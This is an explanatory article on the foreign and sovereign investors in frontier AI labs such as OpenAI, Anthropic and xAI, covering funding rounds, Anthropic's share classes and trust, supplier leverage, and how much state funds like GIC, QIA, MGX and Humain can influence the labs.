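# Foreign and sovereign investors in frontier AI companies, and the companies' part in national security and coalitions of democracies

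## Why frontier AI companies take foreign money, and who has supplied it

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. The three American labs that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which merged in early 2026 with SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company. Foreign companies and governments have helped fund all three. Over the same few years, the US government came to treat the labs' models as a matter of national security.

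### What the money pays for

Most of the money goes on computing power, or "compute", which means specialised chips, the data centres that hold them and the electricity that runs them. To train a model, a lab feeds a huge body of text and other data through a network of billions of adjustable numbers, correcting the numbers slightly as it goes. This takes tens of thousands of chips weeks or months, and the lab pays for it before it has a product to sell. Running the finished model also costs money, because the chips must do new calculations for every request. A lab's costs therefore rise as its models are used more, whereas an ordinary software company can add a customer for almost nothing.

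By June 2026 Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), and one investor described its position as "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt. This is difficult mostly because data centres take a long time to build, so a lab has to order capacity well before it knows how many customers will want it. Anthropic has promised Amazon alone more than $100 billion over a decade for chips and cloud services (Fortune, 2026). Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, counted $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases in the company's October filing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted commitments more broadly and reached roughly $800 billion. By the final prospectus in November the figure was about $900 billion,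 of which $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months of the end of September, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. Four quarters like that would bring in about $67 billion, slightly less than the commitments due in that year, and the company also has to pay salaries.

By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. Anthropic, at least, has so far used the money mainly to back its enormous commitments to suppliers, and much less to cover losses. Google trains comparable models and has advertising profits to spend on them, yet even Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* noted.

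### How the rounds outgrew venture capital

A share is a unit of ownership in a company and usually carries a vote. A young company raises money in funding rounds, labeled by letter (Series A, Series B and so on), in which it creates new shares and sells them to investors it chooses at an agreed price. That price implies a value for the whole company, called the "post-money" valuation when it includes the cash just raised. Dividing the amount raised by the post-money valuation gives the fraction of the company that the round's investors together bought.

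The usual buyers are venture capital firms, which pool money from pension funds, endowments and rich families and spread it over many young companies, most of which fail. That model still roughly fitted the labs in the spring of 2023. Anthropic raised $450 million in May from investors including Google and the venture firm Spark Capital, and the South Korean telecom company SK Telecom added $100 million in August (Reuters, *Google-backed Anthropic raises $100 million from South Korea's SK Telecom*, 2023).

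Funding rounds at frontier AI companies have grown quickly. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, announced a $40 billion round in March 2025 at $300 billion, and closed a $122 billion round a year later at $852 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 and $30 billion in February 2026, when it put its own value at $380 billion (Anthropic, 2026). In May it announced another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That round was 650 times the size of SK Telecom's investment less than three years earlier.

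No venture fund is big enough to meet the capital needs of frontier AI companies. SoftBank, the Japanese telecom and technology group, opened its first Vision Fund in 2017 with $93 billion, which was huge for a technology fund. Even SoftBank turned to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala for sizeable parts of that money (Hancock, 2026, *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*). OpenAI's 2026 round alone was larger than the whole fund.

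Three companies, rather than foreign states, committed most of the money in OpenAI's $122 billion round. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), although $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. That left about $12 billion for the many other investors, who included the state-backed MGX of Abu Dhabi and Temasek of Singapore, according to Tarre's *OpenAI raises USD $122 billion in record AI funding* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing power or chips to the labs, so some of their money comes back to them as revenue.

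Foreign investors have played a larger part in other rounds. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, the full size of that round, and planned to pass $10 billion of it on to co-investors (SoftBank, *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2025). GIC, the Singaporean state fund, led Anthropic's $30 billion round alongside the American firm Coatue (GIC, 2026). It is probably fair to say that the labs needed far more money than venture capital could provide, that American technology companies supplied much of it, and that foreign money made the rounds bigger and faster. It is unclear how much smaller they would have been without it.

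The companies next raised money on the stock market. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public, and anyone can then trade them on an exchange. Axios pointed out that no company had previously listed in the United States at a valuation above $1 trillion. SpaceX, which included xAI, went first, in June 2026. On the eve of the sale, Hancock put its expected valuation at $1.77 trillion. Anthropic followed on 19 November. According to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, ranked the sale above SpaceX's. Zinner put the total at nearly $120 billion, including a private sale to seven technology companies and the extra shares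 that the banks had an option to buy.

OpenAI has not gone public. It confidentially submitted preliminary paperwork to the US securities regulator in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026 in an interview, citing the work still to do on safety, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026).

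Listing on a stock exchange forces an AI company to disclose more and gives it less choice over who invests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), public since October, describes the company's finances and classes of shares, whereas outsiders know OpenAI's investors mostly from announcements and press reports. A private lab can turn down a foreign fund, but a listed one generally can't stop the fund from buying its shares on the exchange.

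### Who the foreign holders are

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns, often built up from oil income or currency reserves. One example is GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. "State-backed investor" is a broader term for any investor that a state owns, funds or directs. Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, to invest in AI, and MGX is working towards more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an AI company, founded MGX.

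A strategic investor is a company that buys shares partly to gain business with the firm it invests in. SK Telecom called itself one in 2023, when it planned to develop a multilingual language model with Anthropic, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Invests 100 Billion KRW in US Anthropic to Strengthen AI Competitiveness*. A strategic investor can also be state-backed. Humain, for example, is an AI company with its own business interests and is backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

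SoftBank is by far the largest foreign investor whose spending is public. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) set out the plan for its latest $30 billion. The company paid the final instalment on 1 October, bringing its total to $64.6 billion for about 13% of OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026). The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) invested in three successive Anthropic funding rounds, according to Zawya. The table lists the main foreign investors by what they bought, though some may have sold shares since.

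| Investor | Home | Kind of investor | Lab and date | Sum, if known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Japan | Strategic investor | OpenAI, latest payment October 2026 | $64.6 billion in all | EconoTimes |
| SK Telecom | South Korea | Strategic investor | Anthropic, August 2023 | $100 million | Reuters |
| Samsung, SK hynix | South Korea | Strategic investors (memory chips) | Anthropic, May 2026 | – | Anthropic |
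| TSMC Partners | Taiwan | Strategic investor (chips) | Anthropic, November 2026 | – | Zinner |
| GIC | Singapore | Sovereign wealth fund | Anthropic, September 2025, February and May 2026 | – | GIC, Anthropic |
| Temasek | Singapore | State-backed investor | Anthropic, February and May 2026; OpenAI, March 2026 | – | Anthropic, Tarre |
| MGX | United Arab Emirates | State-backed investor | Anthropic, February and May 2026; OpenAI, March 2026; xAI, early 2026 | – | Anthropic, Tarre, Hancock |
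| QIA | Qatar | Sovereign wealth fund | xAI, December 2024; Anthropic, September 2025, February and May 2026 | – | Hancock, Zawya |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | State-backed investor | xAI, February 2026, later converted into SpaceX shares | $3 billion | Hancock |
| Kingdom Holding | Saudi Arabia | Prince Alwaleed's investment company | xAI, December 2024 | – | Hancock |
| Oman Investment Authority | Oman | Sovereign wealth fund | xAI, December 2024 | – | Hancock |
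| International Holding Company, Alpha Dhabi | United Arab Emirates | Holding companies | SpaceX, 2022 | – | Hancock |

The dashes are there because Anthropic named the state funds when it announced its 2026 rounds but didn't give their individual sums. All the buyers in the February round together acquired about 8% of the company ($30 billion out of $380 billion), and all those in the May round, some thirty named investors, acquired a little under 7%. Each state fund therefore probably holds a few percent at most, even if it bought in several rounds. According to Zinner's account of the prospectus, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google held 13.4%.

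The same investors have backed rival companies. MGX has shares in all three American labs, and QIA bought shares in two. According to Semafor, Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on moral and national-security grounds but later changed course. Labs outside the United States have foreign shareholders too. In September 2025, ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, the leading French lab, for about 11% of its shares.

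### Why governments began to treat the labs as security assets

Who gets access to a frontier model, and when, matters a great deal, partly because of software security. A model that writes good code can also find flaws in other people's code. An attacker can use those flaws to break into a bank or a power grid, while a defender can use the same model to find them first. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline, as Fortune (2026) reported. Governments have long restricted weapons technology in this way, but they had rarely restricted a commercial product that customers were already using.

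Armed forces also want to use the models, which can bring the labs into conflict with the government. Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted access to its models. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label it typically reserves for foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

The rivalry with China is behind both. The Commerce Department began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, on the view that a lead in AI would become a military and economic lead. On that view, foreign capital can seem to help American security. In a report that Hancock quoted, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research group, argued that the Gulf's eagerness to build quickly and at scale offers Washington "an external accelerator". One example is Stargate UAE,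 a data-centre project in Abu Dhabi that G42 is developing with OpenAI, SoftBank and several American companies.

But a partner that speeds up a company's work may also want a say in it. The chairman of MGX, an Emirati state fund, is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic announced MGX's latest purchase of its shares about two weeks before the Commerce Department temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. MGX could therefore own part of Anthropic while Emirati citizens were forbidden to use those models.

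Two questions follow. The first is whether investors, especially foreign states, can get a lab to act in their interest when that conflicts with its home country's interest or its stated purpose. The second is who can hold a private company accountable when it acts together with governments. The answer to the first depends on what a shareholder can make a company do.

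## Owning shares, holding votes and being depended on

In a simple company, each share carries one vote and an equal slice of the company's value, so someone who owns a tenth of the shares has a tenth of both. Frontier labs have separated the two, and some companies have influence over a lab that comes from neither. A holder's economic interest is the part of the company's value that it owns. Voting power is the share of stockholder votes it can cast. Control is the power to decide a company's important matters, whether through votes, contracts or seats on the board of directors, the group that oversees the company and appoints its chief executive. Dependence is a company's need for something another party can withhold, such as computing power, cash or a market.

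At Anthropic, the size of a party's stake doesn't determine how many votes it has or how much the company depends on it. Amazon owns about a seventh of the company and generally has no vote. The seven co-founders jointly hold one share that pays nothing and carries just over half of the general vote. A trust with no claim on the company's value picks most of the directors. Broadcom, a chip company, owns less than 0.1% of Anthropic, but it leases equipment to Anthropic for about $125 billion over five years and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion towards the rent.

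### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose along with stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic set out five classes of common stock in its October filing.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in all |
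| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

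GIC, MGX and the other state funds are financial investors, not suppliers, so they presumably hold Class A.

The general vote covers most stockholder decisions, including three of the seven board seats. The Trust fills the other four, although one of those seats requires additional approval, according to Zinner. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warned against adding the founders' 50.1% to the Trust's board majority, because the two are shares of different votes.

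Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that new stock doesn't dilute the founders' share, and that the founders keep it even if they give away almost all their other shares. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. It lapses only when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

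The founders also have votes from Class A shares, of which each owns about 240 million. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) takes its share counts from the final prospectus and puts the Class A total at roughly 8.5 billion. By those counts, the founders own about a fifth of the Class A shares and can cast about 60% of the general vote if they act together. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities under agreements that the charities can't revoke. Amodei's own economic interest is small. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (Reuters, 2026) put it at about 2%, citing another outlet's unnamed source, and 240 million shares would be 1.8%.

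Anthropic told prospective buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. This is an extreme version of a common arrangement, the division of stock into classes. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class, according to figures Lichtenberg took from the finance professor Jay Ritter.

### Who can overrule the Trust

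The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five places for trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. In October, one place was vacant. The other four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own colleagues and successors. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, and one of its members is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

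The Trust can stop Anthropic's decisions, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) said, but only indirectly. Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI noted, so they have to work mainly through the directors they choose. Before the listing, Anthropic had to warn the Trust about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) interpreted these warnings as meant to give the Trust time to act through its directors.

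The Trust's four board seats have not always given it a majority. In early October, one of them was empty, which left three directors the Trust had chosen and three others. The chief executive could break a tie.

Outsiders had worried for years that stockholders could get rid of the Trust. The 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it on terms that Anthropic had not published. By October 2026, loops could find no such power in the company's charter. Changing the Trust's special share required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. But the agreement that governs the Trust was still secret, and loops suspected that it contained a way around these requirements.

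Anthropic published the trust agreement with its October filing. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, and that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left. Employees seem to take part in this arrangement through their Class E stock. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the stock as a tie-breaking vote on some issues. Employees lose it if they go to work for a rival.

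In Mowshowitz's reading, an outside investor can't get rid of the Trust by buying shares and would have to win over the founders and much of the staff. That seems much harder for a foreign government than investing money.

The listing also reduced outside investors' formal power. Holders of preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, used to elect one director of their own. Under an earlier charter, certain matters, listed in a secret agreement, needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board. A veto like that can give an investor partial control with far less than a majority of votes. The general vote now fills all three seats that the Trust doesn't, and the founders hold a majority of that vote.

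### What a foreign fund's votes are worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of Anthropic's capital is non-voting and that a foreign fund owns 2% of all the capital, entirely in Class A. Class A then makes up 70% of the capital, and the fund owns 2/70 of it, or about 2.9%. All Class A shares carry 49.9% of the general vote, so the fund casts 49.9% × 2/70, or about 1.4%. In general, a holder whose Class A shares make up a fraction *s* of all the capital casts 49.9% × *s*/(1 − *n*) of the vote, where *n* is the fraction of the capital that is non-voting.

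The fund has no say over the four directors the Trust elects, and the founders can outvote it on the other three. At the listing price of $83, it would have paid about $22 billion for its shares.

The 30% assumption is roughly correct. Amazon, Google and six other suppliers held about 29.5% of the outstanding shares after the listing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' counts. A charitable fund that Anthropic owns held another 6%, also in Class N.

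The fund would gain a little voting power if the founders deadlocked, because their share of the vote would then be divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The fund's 2.9% of Class A would in effect become 2.9% of the whole vote. The same would happen if the founders' share lapsed, but the board would then also split into three groups serving three-year terms, so stockholders could replace only some directors each year. KSL noted that companies once used this structure to fend off hostile takeovers.

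An investor could also gain votes by buying shares from a supplier such as Amazon. Class N shares generally convert to Class A when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its entire holding to a single foreign fund, the fund would gain votes that Amazon never had. It would hold roughly 9% of the total, still well below the founders' share.

Public benefit status matters most if someone tries to buy the whole company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis said Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than the price, so a rich foreign bidder could not rely on the argument that they must accept a high offer.

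### Control at OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the Foundation owned about 26% of the business, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Later share sales have changed these percentages. The Foundation appoints every director of the business and can dismiss them. Microsoft's stake gave it no comparable power, and SoftBank's 13% doesn't entitle it to choose the board either. OpenAI is still private, so SoftBank or others may have negotiated vetoes that outsiders can't see.

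Elon Musk mostly controls xAI. Before SpaceX merged with xAI, filings with the US communications regulator showed that Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes. His shares therefore carried, on average, about five times as many votes each as everyone else's. The merger and the listing will have changed the exact figures. Saudi Arabia's Humain, now a SpaceX shareholder, can try to persuade Musk but has too few votes to outvote him.

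None of this gives a foreign investor control of a lab, but an investor can have influence without control. When OpenAI's directors used their formal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to go. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology, so it could plausibly have carried on the work without OpenAI. It's hard to say how much of the outcome was due to Microsoft and how much to the employees, who had their own reasons for wanting Altman back.

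### Amazon and Google as owners and suppliers

Amazon and Google are the two suppliers most deeply involved in Anthropic, and reports differ on their holdings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) used pre-sale projections that assumed a price of $74 a share. *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the final figures as 14.6% and 13.4%. Anthropic had diluted existing holders by enlarging the public sale from the 825 million shares in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to 980 million. Google had also committed a fixed $10 billion to its latest purchase, which bought fewer shares at $83 each than it would have at $74.

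Both figures for Amazon seem to exceed a reported 12% cap on its stake because Amazon invested some of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes have a face value of $6.2 billion and convert into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. The cap limits how many of them can convert at any time. At the listing, some of the notes converted into about 293 million shares. The rest can convert at the end of a quarter if there is room under the cap, or Anthropic repays them in cash when they fall due.

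After the conversion, Amazon had 1.936 billion shares, or 14.6% of the 13.2 billion outstanding. Conversion presumably stopped when Amazon reached the 12% cap, which would mean the cap is measured against about 16.1 billion shares. That wider count would include some shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those for employees' stock options. It is plausible because Cape Fear Advisors put the widest count at 18.1 billion. The cap offers little protection against Amazon, which could have waived it but chose not to, and which would own 23.6% if every note were converted.

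Amazon's and Google's contracts with Anthropic probably matter more than their shares. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. These two promises make up about a quarter of its total commitments. The two companies, along with Microsoft, also sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. Such sales made up 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, compared with 48% a year earlier and 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the arrangement lets the cloud companies, which sell competing models, see its prices and commercial terms.

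Some of their funding also comes with conditions. Rijo found in the contracts that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and that Amazon's money depends partly on computing capacity. Anthropic redacted the targets. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that in July Amazon still had $15 billion to provide under its agreement, which expires 30 months after an event such as a listing. On the eve of the listing, Google's agreement offered another $20 billion. Zinner explained that Google's $10 billion share purchase used up half of that, so Anthropic got the $10 billion at once and no longer had to meet the conditions for it.

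Broadcom's terms are the most explicit. Anthropic can use its $42 billion of notes only to pay rent on equipment it leases from Broadcom, and receives no cash. The notes normally charge 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic draws on them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic doesn't have to pay the interest as it falls due, but unpaid interest is added to the debt every quarter. Broadcom can therefore make borrowing expensive for Anthropic without casting a vote.

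### When a threat to withhold is credible

*Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), by the sociologist Richard Emerson, treats one party's power over another as the other's dependence on it. A party is more dependent the more it needs what the other controls and the harder that is to get elsewhere. Anthropic needs computing power more than almost anything else. Having several suppliers reduces its dependence on each, but replacing a big one would be slow, partly because engineers have to adapt their software to different chips.

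A supplier may not get everything it wants, even from a lab that depends on it. If the supplier threatens to stop supplying the lab unless it makes a concession, the lab should give in only if it believes the threat and losing the supply would hurt it more than the concession. It shouldn't believe the threat if stopping would hurt the supplier more than the concession would help it. The threat can therefore fail because the supplier also needs the lab, even when the lab would suffer far more than the supplier would.

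Anthropic, for example, owes Amazon at least $11 billion a year on average. At the listing price, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth $161 billion and its remaining notes about $128 billion. If cutting Anthropic off lowered Anthropic's share price by even 10%, Amazon would lose about $29 billion on paper, more than two and a half years of Anthropic's minimum payments. Amazon would also lose its fees from selling Claude and presumably face a lawsuit. An ordinary commercial concession would probably not be worth that much.

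I would not expect this to hold everywhere, and neither should Anthropic.

Smaller kinds of pressure do much less harm to the supplier itself. It can deliver late, or serve another customer first when chips are scarce, and the lab may not be able to tell whether this was deliberate. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the cloud companies might put their own needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested". Amazon is also a large investor in OpenAI, so if Anthropic lost customers, some might go to another company that Amazon partly owns. Google would hope to win them for its own model, Gemini.

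Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she led the US Federal Trade Commission, said they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. Zinner pointed out that having contractual rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic, and there is no documented case of Amazon or Google doing so. If a government ordered a supplier to stop serving Anthropic, though, the supplier's own losses would no longer decide the matter.

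Among foreign shareholders, the chip companies are the ones that could withhold supplies. TSMC, which makes advanced chips in Taiwan, owns about 0.05% of Anthropic through its investment arm. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need: the American company Micron and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix. All three joined Anthropic's May funding round, according to GIC (2026). A halt in their production would hurt Anthropic far more than any vote by a Gulf fund. But they supply the whole industry and have no obvious reason to single out one customer.

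A fund that has only bought shares is in a weaker position because it can't take its money back. It can sell the shares or refuse to join the next funding round. Refusing is a serious threat to a lab that is running out of cash, but much less so to Anthropic, which kept about $117 billion from its listing. A state that also provides data-centre sites has more to withhold.

### Holdings that don't appear in filings

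US rules require a listed company to name anyone who owns more than 5% of any class of its voting shares, and to disclose the holdings of its directors and top executives. For Anthropic, 5% of Class A is about 420 million shares, worth about $35 billion at the listing price. A foreign state could therefore own a stake worth billions of dollars without appearing in the company's list of large holders. Before the October filing, outsiders could only estimate even Amazon's percentage, which Fortune put in the "mid-to-high teens".

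Large investment managers must file quarterly lists of their US-listed shares, and some state funds, including Temasek and Mubadala, already do. The lists for the end of 2026 are due in February 2027 and may show some holdings in Anthropic. They won't show which states hold shares indirectly through an American venture fund, because the fund would report those shares as its own.

Supply relationships can be just as hard to see. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examined eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and data-centre hosts. Both sides named the relationship in their 2026 filings in only four cases. Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, for example, but didn't mention Akamai in its prospectus.

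## When the investor is a state: Gulf and Singaporean funds

A foreign fund that owns a few percent of Anthropic can't outvote the founders and doesn't supply chips that it could withhold. State funds still attract more suspicion than other shareholders, because their owners run armies and intelligence services and may want more from a lab than a financial return. How much this matters depends partly on whether a fund's managers choose its investments themselves or carry out their government's wishes.

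### When a purchase counts as an act of the state

International law has a test for a similar problem. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts legal rules, published articles on when a state is responsible for the conduct of others. According to its commentary, a state isn't responsible for what a company does merely because it owns the company, but it can be if it used its ownership to achieve a particular result. Buying shares isn't a breach of international law, which is what the articles cover, but the same distinction is useful here. An investment by GIC in Anthropic would be an act of the state if Singapore's government told GIC to make it so that Singapore would get better access to Claude, but an ordinary investment of government money if GIC's managers simply thought the shares were cheap.

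Outsiders rarely see a government's instructions to its fund, so they have to rely on indirect signs. One is who appoints the managers, since a manager whom a ruler can dismiss may not need to be told what the ruler wants. Another is the fund's stated purpose, because a fund set up to build a national AI industry has a reason to pass over a more profitable investment. Secrecy makes a political motive harder to detect but doesn't prove there is one. Links to security services probably matter most for a frontier lab, because a spy agency could use information about the lab's models that a pension fund would have no use for.

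| Investor | Who is in charge | Stated purpose | What it discloses | Links to security services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIC | A board that includes senior politicians | Preserve and increase Singapore's reserves | Long-run returns, but not its total assets | None known at the top |
| QIA | A board that Qatar's emir appoints | Save for future generations and diversify the economy | Some deals, seldom the sums | None known at the top |
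| MGX | The UAE's national security adviser, as chairman | Invest in AI and related technology | Some deals and the size of its first fund | Direct, through the chairman |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia's crown prince, as chairman | Build a Saudi AI industry | Some deals, including its $3 billion in xAI | Its chairman also heads the government |

GIC's purchases mostly resemble those of a large pension fund, and Singapore's government says it leaves individual investments to the managers. The fund can still look political because Lee Hsien Loong, a former prime minister, has long chaired it, and because Singapore keeps the size of its reserves secret, on the grounds that speculators could use the number to attack its currency. When GIC led Anthropic's February 2026 round, it called itself "a global institutional investor".

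QIA manages more than $580 billion, according to *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* (Darasha). When it announced its first investment in Anthropic, it did not say how much it had bought, as *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) noted.

MGX is much closer to the state. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is a brother of the UAE's president and also chairs G42, one of MGX's two founders. According to EnterpriseAM, MGX's habit of backing rival labs mirrors the UAE's effort to be a neutral partner to everyone. But MGX has some commercial discipline. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX closed its first fund with $49 billion in commitments from investors. Any outsiders among them presumably want a return whatever Abu Dhabi's foreign policy is.

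Humain is the clearest case of a state pursuing an industrial policy. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, launched it in 2025 and chairs the sovereign wealth fund that backs it. Humain builds data centres, and it had agreed to develop one in Saudi Arabia with xAI before it invested in the company. According to Hancock, Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12% of its economic output by the end of the decade, and the UAE wants 40% by 2031. Buying shares in a lab can help a state meet such a target even if the state doesn't seek control of the lab's models.

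The signs also don't show the motive for any particular purchase. MGX told Bloomberg that it had a gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares at the close of the first day's trading, when they stood at $97.17, Varghese reported. A fund with no political aims would also have wanted that return. The gain also roughly indicates the size of the stake. Even if MGX had paid nothing, it would have needed about 206 million shares, or at least 1.5% of the company, to gain $20 billion. If it had paid half the closing price on average, it would own about 3%.

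### What the funds have promised

Governments faced this problem before frontier labs existed. In 2007 and 2008, state funds from the Gulf and Asia put tens of billions of dollars into Western banks that the financial crisis had weakened. In March 2008 the US Treasury, Abu Dhabi and Singapore agreed that state funds should invest only on commercial grounds, rather than to advance their governments' geopolitical goals. That October a larger group of states, working with the International Monetary Fund, published the 24 Santiago Principles. Singapore, Qatar and the UAE belonged to the group, and Saudi Arabia was an observer.

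Under the principles, each fund should separate its owner's role from its managers' decisions, publish its purpose, and explain in general terms how it votes its shares. It should aim for the best financial return for the risk it takes (Principle 19), and it shouldn't use privileged information or improper government influence to compete with private investors (Principle 20). A fund that got a spy agency's help in judging a lab would presumably violate Principle 20.

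The principles are voluntary, and funds largely assess their own compliance. A fund may pursue non-financial aims if it discloses them, so it could openly invest to build up its country's AI industry and still comply. The principles exclude ordinary state-owned companies, which probably leaves out Humain. MGX is a borderline case because it manages investments but exists to advance one technology. The principles therefore fit GIC and QIA better than Humain and MGX, the two investors with the closest links to a ruler.

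### How Anthropic came to take Gulf money

Anthropic's first documented refusal of a sovereign investor came in March 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling Anthropic shares that it had bought for $500 million in 2021. Sovereign funds were interested, but Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia on national-security grounds, according to PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* explained that Anthropic's founders had the right to reject buyers. Anthropic gave up no money by refusing, because the proceeds went to repay FTX's customers.

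It was also narrower than some later accounts suggest. Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, had invested in Anthropic by 2024, according to NBC New York's *Middle Eastern funds are plowing billions of dollars into hottest AI startups*. Court filings in the FTX case named a Mubadala-owned company as the largest buyer of FTX's Anthropic shares, at nearly $500 million. The purchase came well before Anthropic decided to ask Gulf states for money. Yet Semafor described Anthropic as having ruled out the whole region's money, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) called Middle Eastern sovereign wealth a source that Anthropic had previously ignored.

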